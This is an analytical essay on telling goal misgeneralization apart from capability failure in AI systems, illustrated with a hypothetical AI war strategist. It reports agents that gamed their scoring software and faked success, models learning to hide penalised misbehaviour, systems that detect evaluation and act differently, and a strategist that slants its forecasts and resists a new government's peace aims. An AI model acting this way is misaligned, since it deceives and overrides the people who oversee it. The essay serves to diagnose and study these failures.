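Language models learn many habits from text before their final training, so that training may select among habits instead of creating new ones. In *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) built a small example by teaching a language model two habits for answering multiple-choice questions. One, named Alice, was to answer questions labelled A correctly and refuse those labelled B. The other, named Bob, was the reverse. At first the model used each about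 half the time.

The researchers then rewarded correct answers to questions labelled A. Accuracy on those questions rose from 40 to 63 percent, but accuracy on the same questions labelled B fell from 40 percent to zero. Training on B alone had the opposite effect. The original model had scored 65 percent, so the drop on B was not a loss of knowledge. The reward had selected for Alice, including her refusal to answer questions labelled B.

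Their mathematical model of this selection also applies to the strategist. Suppose a system mixes several fixed policies, where policy i has weight w_i and average reward r_i, and the mixture has average reward r̄. Training changes the score that sets each policy's weight at the rate w_i(r_i − r̄). The weights of policies that earn less than the best shrink toward zero. Between two equally good policies, the one with the larger weight grows faster.

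For example, a strategist might begin training with a weight of 30 percent on taking ground, 20 percent on reaching settlements and 50 percent on policies that lose. If winning earns 1 and losing earns 0, the average reward r̄ is 0.5, and the scores for ground and settlements rise at rates of 0.15 and 0.10. The cabinet can't tell from the victories which goal the strategist has, but continued training on such victories would widen the lead of whichever goal was ahead at the start.

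Barzdukas and colleagues also gave a model habits of answering questions labelled with years up to 2024, 2025 or 2026 and refusing later ones. They then trained it on questions labelled 2025, and afterwards on questions labelled 2026. Each round improved the model on that year, but accuracy on 2027 stayed at zero throughout. In principle, a state that retrains its strategist after every war could always have one suited to the last war but not the next. But the researchers planted these habits themselves and call the construction artificial, so the experiment proves that the pattern can happen but doesn't show that ordinary training produces it.

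Simple lack of skill is easy to find in agents, which are language models that carry out tasks over many steps. *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?* (2026) sorts their errors into eight types, including misreading the instructions, guessing instead of looking something up, issuing commands that the software can't interpret, and stopping too early.

Other findings look more like agents pursuing a proxy goal. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in June that agents facing hard tasks routinely took deceptive or overreaching actions to complete them or appear to. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises an August inquiry by METR and Redwood Research, which found that OpenAI's test agents had worked together for days to trick their scoring software into accepting cheats.

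On an easy task, an agent takes the same actions whether it has learned to do the work or only to appear to have done it, so the difference can be seen only on hard tasks. But an agent that fakes success on a hard task may have been trained with a badly chosen reward, rather than having learned the wrong goal from a good one. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) notes that the feedback used to train such agents may reward the appearance of correctness, in which case the agents learned what they were trained to do. An outsider who doesn't know what the developers rewarded can't tell which explanation is right. METR also knew of no agents that had taken egregious actions to gain long-term power outside artificial scenarios, so the evidence concerns how agents handle the task at hand, not larger ambitions.

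*Trustworthy Agentic AI* argues that over a long series of actions, even a small difference between the intended goal and the learned one can affect many later actions before anyone detects it. A long war gives such a difference more time to do harm than any of the four short wars did.

### The same war, lost in two ways

The hypothetical state can't fight across the strait alone. One ally lends it ports and airfields, and the other makes most of its missiles. Both have joined to stop the enemy's attacks on shipping, and neither wants to conquer anything. The enemy's government, unlike the four before it, does not ask for peace when it loses land.

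Suppose the strategist plans this war badly. It schedules the landing based on how fast columns moved on the plains, and it piles up supplies on an open beach within reach of the enemy's drones. It sends the allies' transport ships along the same route every night. The beachhead falls after nine days, and the strategist's next plan is the same one with more troops. The staff can't name any aim these orders serve, since they gain no ground, bring no settlement and get the allies' ships sunk.

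Now suppose the strategist plans the war well, but with the aim of taking territory. Its forces land at two small harbours the enemy has neglected, move supplies only at night, and hold a quarter of the enemy's territory by the fifth month. The enemy's government withdraws inland and fights on. The strategist proposes taking the next province, and then the one after. To keep up the pace, it launches more strikes from the first ally's airfields, and the enemy begins firing missiles at that ally's cities. When the second ally arranges a ceasefire, the strategist advises against it, because the front line would freeze just short of a river the army is about to reach. In the tenth month the first ally closes its ports and the second stops sending missiles.

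| | Ground taken | Settlement | Allies at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each of the four short wars | About a third, within five weeks | Within weeks | Both |
| Coalition war, planned badly | A beach, for nine days | None | Both, after heavy losses |
| Coalition war, planned well for ground | 35%, in ten months | None | Neither |

The badly planned war is a capability failure under both definitions. The well-planned one is a goal failure under Langosco and colleagues' definition, because the strategist skillfully pursues territory but scores badly on what its developers rewarded. Shah and colleagues also require the strategist to be capable of achieving the intended goal. It would meet that condition if, after a little tuning, it could have planned a war that took only the islands that control the strait, offered terms and kept both allies.

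Langosco and colleagues suggest that goal failure might be more dangerous than loss of skill, because a skilled system can use its skill to reach arbitrarily bad results, while an incompetent one risks only accidents. That holds for the agent with the misleading partner, but it applies less well to war, where a failed landing can destroy a division in a day. For a cabinet, the clearer difference is how soon it would notice the failure. Ministers would know within nine days that the landing had failed, but for months the reports from the well-planned war would look like those from the four wars they had won.

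### Cases that strain the definitions

Some systems may have no single goal. The trained CoinRun system had one part that chose moves and another, called the critic, that estimated future reward. The critic's estimates were highest next to the wall at the end of the level, but when Langosco and colleagues made the wall passable, the agent ran through it all 114 times it got there. Its moves fitted the goal of going right, and the critic's estimates the goal of reaching the wall. An AI strategist might similarly write plans by one standard and rate them by another when the staff asks for its opinion.

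Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, measured how consistent learned goals are. They trained 108 agents to reach an object of a particular colour and shape in small mazes, then trained 96 of them on a second object. Afterwards, they had every agent choose between two objects, for 276 different pairs. If an agent has consistent preferences, one number per object should be enough to predict its choices. They fitted these numbers to three-quarters of the pairs, and in the remaining quarter the numbers correctly predicted the more frequent choice 89.7 percent of the time.

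This suggests that a system can have a fairly stable order of preferences in situations outside its training. The study covers one type of network in one kind of maze, with a single training run per agent.

But a strategist's choices might be circular. It might give up an ally to take a port, give up a quick peace to keep an ally, and give up a port to get a quick peace. No ranking of goals fits all three choices, so neither definition gives a clear reason to call the result a goal failure. Calling it a capability failure would mislead the staff if each operation went perfectly. Shah and colleagues treat goals as relative to a setting, which lets us say more usefully that the strategist pursued territory in the spring and peace in the autumn, and that both pursuits harmed the state.

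The model that refused questions labelled B is hard to classify for a different reason. It had the skill to answer, so its capability didn't fail, but refusing is hardly a goal that one can pursue well or badly. Shah and colleagues require that in their own examples the system does some non-trivial task nearly as well as possible. A strategist that could plan a landing but returned no plan would fail the state without meeting that requirement.

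Partial competence is probably the most common hard case. The agents in Monster Gridworld that had trained on short games did eat some apples, and Shah and colleagues place their goal in the middle of a range between the intended one and always preferring shields. A strategist that keeps one of its two allies may also have a goal in that range, or may be mediocre at diplomacy. Whether keeping only one ally counts as a failure depends on what a human staff would have managed, and the formal definitions lack that reference value. *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?* describes a similar borderline error, in which the agent recognises several constraints but misjudges their importance and breaks a core one to satisfy a secondary one.

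A false belief can also look like a wrong goal. Suppose the strategist wants a settlement but keeps advancing because it wrongly expects the enemy to give in after losing one more province. Its orders could be identical to those of a strategist that cares only about territory. Zhao (2025), in *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, describes planning systems that set their own targets and trust them even when they are impossible to reach. Zhao improved these systems by adding a component that judges whether a target is feasible, without changing their ultimate goal. A strategist with a false belief about the enemy needs a similar correction, and retraining its goals would waste time.

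Finally, the state's own aims may change. Suppose the developers trained the strategist to serve the government's aim of controlling the far shore permanently, but in the sixth month a new government takes office and wants peace on any decent terms. The strategist keeps pursuing the old aim competently. This is not a goal failure under either definition, because both measure the strategist against the goal used in its training. Shah and colleagues distinguish between what designers wish for, what they actually specify and what the system does. Here the specification no longer matches the wish, so the developers need to write a new one. But retraining may not fully remove the old aim. In Brown and Young's mazes, agents kept some preference for the features of the first object after training on a second one.

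The judgement changes if the developers trained the strategist to serve whichever government was in office. Shah and colleagues imagine a scheduling assistant that learned before the pandemic to book restaurant tables for a user. When she asks for a video call instead, it tries to persuade her to go to the restaurant. A strategist that answered the new government's request for peace terms by arguing for one more offensive would show the same goal failure.

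Ministers could also change their account of the goal afterwards. A cabinet that asked for territory in the first month and lost its allies in the tenth has an obvious reason to say it wanted a settlement all along. Unless it wrote down its war aims at the start, nobody could tell whether the strategist had departed from its goal or the ministers had given it the wrong one.

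## Telling the two failures apart

Suppose the coalition war across the strait has gone badly and the cabinet must decide what to do about its strategist. The staff will naturally want to give it better maps, fresh reports on the enemy's drones and more training on landings. This will probably help if the strategist lacks skill, but if it has been skilfully pursuing territory instead of the cabinet's goal, it will now take more territory.

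### A planner with two parts

*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) explains the difference using a planner whose knowledge is separate from its goals. Its transition model predicts the situation that each action will lead to, and its reward model scores each predicted situation. The planner adds up the scores for each of many possible sequences of actions and acts on the sequence with the highest total. PlaNet, a program from 2018, works this way and replans at every step.

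A better transition model usually reduces capability failures, because the planner makes fewer wrong predictions. But if the reward model is biased, better predictions can make a goal failure worse, since the planner pursues the wrong goal more competently.

In the table below, a planner must choose one of three operations. "Worth" is the value of the result to the state, where 100 is a quick settlement with both allies still supporting it and zero is the position before the war.

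| Operation | Predicted worth | Predicted ground | True worth | True ground |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take the islands in the strait and offer terms | 80 | 5% | 80 | 5% |
| Land on the open beach | 90 | 40% | −20 | 0% |
| Land at two small harbours and push inland | 20 | 10% | −60 | 35% |

A planner whose reward model scores worth to the state will choose the beach, and so will one whose reward model scores ground. The landing fails either way, and the cabinet can't tell from the result which planner it has. If the staff then corrects all the predictions, the planner that scores worth switches to the islands, and the result improves from −20 to 80. The planner that scores ground switches to the harbours, and the result falls from −20 to −60.

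So a lack of skill can hide a wrong goal. The ministers would be right to call the beach landing a capability failure in both cases, but in one of them, making the strategist more skilled would expose a worse problem, its wrong goal.

The diagnosis also affects which parts of the strategist's work the state can keep using. If only its goal is wrong, its forecasts may still be good, and officers could use them to choose plans themselves. If its predictions are wrong, neither its forecasts nor its plans are reliable.

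Few modern systems are divided into two labelled parts. Ngo and colleagues think that a single network could represent outcomes and plans implicitly, but they say that how far existing networks do this is an open question. The staff therefore has to infer the cause of a failure from what the strategist recommends and predicts.

### Errors that scatter and errors that lean

One way to start is to ask the strategist the same question many times. Suppose the staff asks how much of the enemy's territory the state should aim to hold when the fighting stops, and the right answer is the islands, which make up 5 percent. One strategist answers 0, 12, 3, 1 and 9 percent on five runs. Another answers 33, 36, 35, 34 and 37 percent.

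Statisticians split the average squared error of such answers into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance from the right answer to the average answer. Variance is the average squared distance of the answers from their own average. The scattered strategist has a bias of zero and a variance of 22. The other has a bias of 30 (900 when squared) and a variance of 2. Its errors lean towards more ground, as expected from a goal failure.

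But a false belief can also push errors consistently in one direction. A strategist that aims for a settlement but uses an old map that shows the enemy's missile batteries far inland might recommend 20 percent every time. A goal failure can also look scattered if the staff measures the wrong thing. A strategist that aims to gain territory might propose a different province on every run, and the staff would see the pattern only if it added up the territory.

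#### A study of bias and variance in language models

*The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) uses this split to study how language models fail. It defines a model's error-incoherence as the share of its error that comes from variance. Error-incoherence is zero if the model makes the same mistake every time and one if its mistakes have no consistent direction. Most of the experiments used at least 30 answers to each question from the same model.

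Two of the tests, GPQA on advanced science and MMLU on general knowledge, were multiple-choice. In a third, SWE-bench, the models fixed bugs in real software, and automatic tests checked the fixes. The researchers also used questions about AI safety, such as how a model responds to the prospect of being disconnected. They also trained small networks to imitate an optimiser, a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. The other models were Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, which are commercial, and several sizes of the openly available Qwen3. These all date from 2025, and newer models may behave differently.

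Errors became less consistent on every task as the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Harder questions take more reasoning, so difficulty alone might have explained this. Hägele and colleagues therefore compared longer and shorter attempts at the same question. The longer attempts were about as accurate, but their errors were clearly less consistent.

The effect of model size was mixed. Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors overall. As size increased, the remaining errors became more consistent on easy questions and tended to become less consistent on the hardest ones, though the second trend was noisy. Among the networks that imitated an optimiser, the larger ones reduced bias much faster than variance, meaning they learned the right target sooner than they learned to pursue it consistently.

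In another experiment, averaging several answers from o4-mini reduced variance in inverse proportion to the number of answers and left bias unchanged. A staff could use averaging as a check. Averaging ten answers from the scattered strategist would cut its variance from 22 to about 2, but the other strategist's squared bias would still be 900. The check works for advice, but not for orders that troops have already carried out.

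Hägele and colleagues conclude that failures of advanced AI will more often resemble industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. That conclusion is much less secure for an AI strategist, because their main tests had known right answers, which a war doesn't have. They believe the training objectives behind their tasks were sound, and they expect errors from a badly specified objective to dominate as models improve. Their tasks also didn't separate a goal from a proxy that had accompanied it in training, which is the condition that produces goal failures. A model that always picks the same wrong answer in a science test may have learned a false fact rather than a wrong goal.

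*Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, by a forum writer called RobertM, also questions the measure. It points out that a model with tiny errors can score as highly incoherent if most of that error is variance, and that this score wouldn't show whether the model pursues goals contrary to its users' interests. By the same measure, RobertM adds, a rock is perfectly coherent. He also objects that the study assumes away systems that deceive their overseers. Sohl-Dickstein, one of the paper's researchers, replied that the measure is undefined for a rock until someone gives the rock an objective. He argued that a deceptive system would consistently reach an outcome people didn't want, which the measure would count as bias. That is right if the test includes an occasion on which the system would act on its hidden aim, but a physics exam wouldn't reveal a strategist's bias toward taking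 ground.

*The Hot Mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* accepts the finding but argues that the scatter mixes failures with different causes and remedies. *Another short critique of the Anthropic Hot Mess paper* argues that the experiments don't settle whether the conclusion is true. A staff that uses the method should at least look at the size of the bias as well as its share of the error, because a bias that is a small share of a very large error can still lose a war.

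### Harm that the strategist had forecast

The strategist's forecasts can be more useful than its repeated answers for telling the two failures apart. In a capability failure, its predictions are usually wrong, so it will seldom have predicted the harm, whereas in a goal failure it may have predicted the harm correctly and recommended the plan anyway.

Suppose the staff goes through the records of the coalition war and lists ten bad outcomes, such as the day an ally closed its ports. In eight of them, the strategist's own written forecast had said that the harm was likely. Suppose also that a strategist forecasts such harm 20 percent of the time under capability failure and 80 percent of the time under goal failure. Each forecast harm is then four times as likely under goal failure, and each unforeseen one is four times as likely under capability failure. If the ten cases are independent,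 the evidence favours goal failure by

(0.8/0.2)⁸ × (0.2/0.8)² = 4⁸/4² = 4,096 to 1.

The ten outcomes might instead all follow from one decision, such as continuing to fly strikes from the first ally's airfields. If the strategist made one forecast about that decision and repeated it every week, the staff has one case of foreseen harm, and the evidence is only 4 to 1.

If a staff initially thought capability failure ten times as likely as goal failure, the 4,096 to 1 figure should lead it to think goal failure about 410 times as likely as capability failure. With the 4 to 1 figure, it should still think capability failure two and a half times as likely as goal failure.

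The 20 and 80 percent rates are also assumptions. If they were 40 and 60 percent, ten independent cases would favour goal failure by only about 11 to 1. The staff can partly check the assumption by counting how often the strategist gave similar warnings before plans that went well. If it warns of trouble with allies before 80 percent of all its plans, the staff can learn very little from its eight warnings.

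Harm that the strategist forecast is also not always a failure. A strategist that serves the state faithfully will predict deaths in a necessary landing and still recommend it. The staff should therefore count forecast harm as a failure only when a better plan was available by the state's own standards. To check this, the staff can ask the strategist in advance to forecast the results of the plans it rejects as well as the one it prefers.

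#### Forecasts that mislead

All of this assumes the forecasts are honest. In the comments under Steven Byrnes's essay *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, one reader suggested that people ask an AI system what would happen if they took a certain course, then judge the answer by their own values. Byrnes replied that the system would have a lot of room to make the same course look good or bad. If the system decides which facts are relevant and which comparisons are apt, its values shape the answer. A strategist that pursues territory could describe an ally's protests accurately but mention them only on page 40 of its report, where they are easy to miss.

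Training can make the two failures harder to tell apart. Ngo and colleagues warn that when developers penalise the misbehaviour they catch, a system may learn to misbehave in ways they don't notice. If developers penalised the strategist whenever it forecast harm and recommended the plan anyway, it might learn to leave out the forecast. A goal failure would then look like poor foresight. If the strategist had forecast only two of ten harms, that would therefore be weaker evidence of poor foresight than it appears.

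It helps to ask for forecasts that the staff can score later, such as the probability that the first ally closes its ports within six months. A strategist that slants these forecasts will score poorly over time. But if it slants only the few that matter most to its goal, the staff may not have enough results to notice.

### Making ground and settlement conflict

A more direct test is to simulate a war in which the proxy and the goal require different orders. For example, the enemy might offer acceptable peace terms if the state gives back most of the land it has taken. Suppose a strategist that aims for a settlement would accept 90 percent of the time, and one that aims for ground would accept only 10 percent of the time. A single refusal would then favour the explanation that the strategist aims for ground by 9 to 1.

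The refusal might still come from a false belief, for example that the enemy will break the agreement. The staff can make this less likely by stating in the scenario that the enemy will keep it.

The conflict has to be clear. In a maze experiment by Langosco and colleagues, a simulated mouse always found cheese in the upper right corner during training. When the researchers put the cheese elsewhere, the mouse still went to the corner. They then trained more agents with the cheese placed randomly within a region around that corner, and gradually enlarged the region. The agents kept relying on location until the region was quite large. Likewise, if a staff changes its training wars only slightly, for example by having the enemy hold out two weeks longer, the strategist may keep its preference for ground.

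The staff can also ask the strategist to rate situations instead of making plans. Langosco and colleagues studied their CoinRun agent's critic, the part that estimates future reward, by comparing the values it gave to 950 images, some with a coin in view and some without. The coin made no noticeable difference to the values at any stage of the level. The staff could show the strategist pairs of situations at the end of a war that differ only in whether an ally has left. If the ratings are the same, the ally's departure doesn't affect them, though the strategist may use a different standard when it plans.

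Langosco and colleagues' formal comparison of agents and devices can't replace such tests, because it classed both the policy that walked to the old goal square and one that always found the real goal as agents. They add that systems made up of several agents don't fit the method well, and a staff system may well contain dozens.

This method, like moving the coin in training, works only if the staff has guessed the right proxy. A strategist may also detect that it is being tested. Ngo and colleagues cite an experiment in which digital organisms, small programs that evolve, came to detect when they were being evaluated, stopped the unwanted behaviour, and resumed it afterwards. If a strategist can tell a simulation from a real war, its choice of peace in the simulation is weak evidence of what it would do in the war.

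### Whether better information helps

The staff can also give the strategist accurate facts that it lacked when it made its bad plan, and ask it to plan again. If the new plan brings a settlement closer, the bad plan probably came from a lack of knowledge. If the new plan takes more ground and leaves the settlement further off, the strategist's goal is probably wrong.

The choice of facts makes a large difference. Suppose the staff tells the strategist that the first ally will close its ports in the tenth month unless the strikes from its airfields stop. A strategist that aims for a settlement would stop the strikes, but one that aims for ground might stop them too, because it needs the ports to supply its advance. A more revealing fact would be that the ally will stay until the last battle and then leave the alliance for good, because that gives a strategist that aims for ground no reason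 to change its plan.

Sometimes the plan will not change. The new fact might not matter to the strategist's goal, or the strategist might lack the skill to use it. So a lack of improvement alone doesn't show that the goal is wrong.

The staff should run this test in simulation. In a live war, the better information might send the army to the harbours.

### Which failure grows likelier as systems improve

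The tests start from a view of how likely each failure is, and AI researchers disagree about how those likelihoods will change as systems become more capable. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit concerned with the risks of AI, thinks goals will be the greater problem. In *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), he argues that a system's capabilities will carry over to new conditions further than its alignment will.

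His main reason is that a system can learn the same lessons about accurate thinking and good planning from many different tasks. He compares good thinking to a well that systems slide into from many starting points. No comparable force pulls a system's goals towards what its makers wanted. His analogy is human evolution, which selected people for passing on their genes and gave them appetites for food and sex. Once people could reason about reproduction, they kept the appetites but used condoms to avoid having children.

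In a passage Byrnes quotes, Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that "reality hits back" at false beliefs but not at goals that merely fitted the training cases. *Some reasons alignment doesn't generalise well*, an essay written at Goodfire AI, gives an example. A model might learn from flawed data that the answers to logarithm problems usually begin with a 2. When it uses such an answer, its code fails or its bridge design doesn't hold, and it can trace the mistake. A model that has learned to make people dependent on it gets no such signal, because nothing fails from its own point of view.

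The same difference would apply to an AI strategist. If it overestimates how fast columns can move through mud, they arrive late and it can revise its estimate. If it values gaining territory above peace, it counts a week in which the army advanced and the peace talks collapsed as a good one.

#### The case on the other side

Millidge (2024), in *Alignment Likely Generalizes Further Than Capabilities*, argues the reverse, mainly because judging is easier than doing. The part of a system that scores results is often a small addition to a much larger model and works well enough with little training. Checking a proof is generally easier than finding one. Young children know what they want long before they can get it, and adults seldom mistake a bad situation for a good one. A system uncertain whether a result is good can also assume that it is bad, but there is no such simple rule for choosing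 how to act under uncertainty.

On this view, a strategist trained on a large body of human writing has been exposed to what people think of ruinous victories and lost allies. It could recognise a good peace well before it could plan one, and it would fail mostly through lack of skill. Millidge acknowledges that a system trained hard against the part of itself that scores outcomes might find and exploit flaws in that part, and that nobody has settled which values to instil.

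Soares had already answered part of this argument. He doesn't count a model's correct answers to moral questions as evidence that it will act on them. After all, people who understand evolution still don't eat for the sake of their genes. The crux is therefore whether a system that understands what its users value will also pursue it, and Millidge's examples are mostly evidence of understanding.

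Others have disputed the analogy with evolution. Quintin Pope, according to Byrnes, argues that humans pulled ahead of other animals largely because they pass on ideas far more efficiently, and that language models already do this. He therefore doesn't expect the sudden jump in ability that Soares fears. A commenter on Soares's essay notes that evolution selected behaviour directly, while a planner with separate parts can learn what to value separately from how the world works. The commenter thinks this should help goals carry over to new conditions, though not nearly enough to solve the problem.

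One premise on Soares's side, that real-world feedback corrects capability failures, is weaker in war. Byrnes lists military strategy among the fields that, unlike chess or formal mathematics, lack a ready source of perfect judgement. Because years pass between wars, a strategist gets real-world feedback slowly, so lasting capability failures are more plausible in war than in programming.

#### The evidence in 2026

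Recent evidence is mixed. Hägele and colleagues' networks learned the right target before they learned to reach it reliably, which fits Millidge's view. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* describes something closer to the pursuit of a proxy: Anthropic's Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 often seek apparent success and barely try on tasks that are hard to check, although Anthropic's own descriptions suggest the models are well aligned. The article acknowledges that training which rewards such behaviour could explain some of it. These are one experienced user's impressions, and a model that produces poor essays may just be bad at writing them.

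Another finding suggests that a little training data can shape a model's character well beyond what the data covers. In an interview with Qureshi from the summer of 2026, the researcher Owain Evans describes a model that his team trained on harmless-looking personal facts, such as a favourite soup and a favourite composer. The model inferred that the preferences were Adolf Hitler's and began to identify as him. The interview also raises the possibility that good behaviour spreads in the same way. If so, goals may carry over widely without anyone being able to predict which ones.

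Both sides can say that the decisive test hasn't happened yet. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* argues that the hardest form of the problem hasn't arrived, because people can still read current models' work and understand what they are doing. Byrnes says that present models can't settle the dispute because they don't yet learn and build on their own discoveries without limit, as human societies do. Soares admits it is inconvenient for his view that most of the early evidence he would expect to see has already appeared without persuading sceptics.

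The dispute matters most to the cabinet when the cabinet's own evidence is weak. Suppose one minister accepts Soares's argument and starts at 4 to 1 in favour of goal failure, while another accepts Millidge's and starts at 4 to 1 against. If the ten bad outcomes count as one case, the first minister ends at 16 to 1 and the second at even odds, and they will probably want different remedies. If the ten are independent, the ministers end at about 16,000 to 1 and 1,000 to 1 in favour of goal failure, and have little reason to disagree.

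### Baiting a strategist that pursues ground

An enemy who works out that the strategist aims to take ground can use this against it. Goodhart's law holds that a measure tends to stop being a good guide once people aim at it. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes several ways this happens. In the adversarial kind, someone who knows which measure you are pursuing arranges things so that pursuing it serves their ends instead of yours.

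Suppose the enemy across the strait has a barren plateau that makes up 30 percent of his territory but holds 3 percent of his people and no ports or factories. He leaves it almost undefended and puts his best troops around the strait. The state has 12 brigades and needs one to garrison each 5 percent of the enemy's territory. A strategist that pursues ground would take the plateau, since nothing else offers so much land for so few losses. The weekly reports would show a rapid advance, but six of the 12 brigades would be tied up guarding the plateau, the enemy's missiles would still threaten shipping, and his government would have no new reason to make peace.

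The enemy can also use bait to strain the alliance. He could leave open a stretch of land that the army can reach only with heavy air support from the first ally's airfields, then fire missiles at that ally's cities in response. He could accept the second ally's ceasefire proposals whenever the army is a few days from reaching a river. Each time the strategist advised against the ceasefire, the second ally would have another reason to stop sending missiles.

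Greater skill doesn't protect against this failure. The circular trap in Go worked because KataGo misjudged the position, and KataGo lost somewhat less often when it searched further. A strategist that takes the plateau has made no mistake by its own standard, so searching further would only help it take the plateau sooner. Retraining on the results could make the problem worse if the developers score the advance as a success.

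Human commanders have made the same mistake without anyone baiting them. Napoleon took Moscow in September 1812 and waited there about five weeks for the Russian emperor, Alexander, to ask for peace, as beaten rulers had done before. Alexander never did, and the French army began its retreat with winter close. The Russians hadn't planned the loss of Moscow as a trap, since they had fought a great battle at Borodino to keep Napoleon from reaching the city, but it had the same effect.

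Neither the cabinet nor an enemy can learn the strategist's goal from the four short wars, because seeking ground and seeking a settlement led to the same orders. The enemy would have to create a situation in which the two goals call for different orders. In a border clash, for example, he could offer a fair truce while leaving a worthless valley open. A refusal would be good evidence that the strategist wants ground, although the strategist might have refused because it distrusted the truce. If he wrongly concludes that it wants ground, he may give up a plateau to an army that then uses it to bargain.

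The state can stage the same choice in simulation first, with its own officers playing the enemy and trying to mislead the strategist. The officers would be running the test of conflicting goals with a motive to find the proxy, so they would be more likely to think of one that the developers missed.
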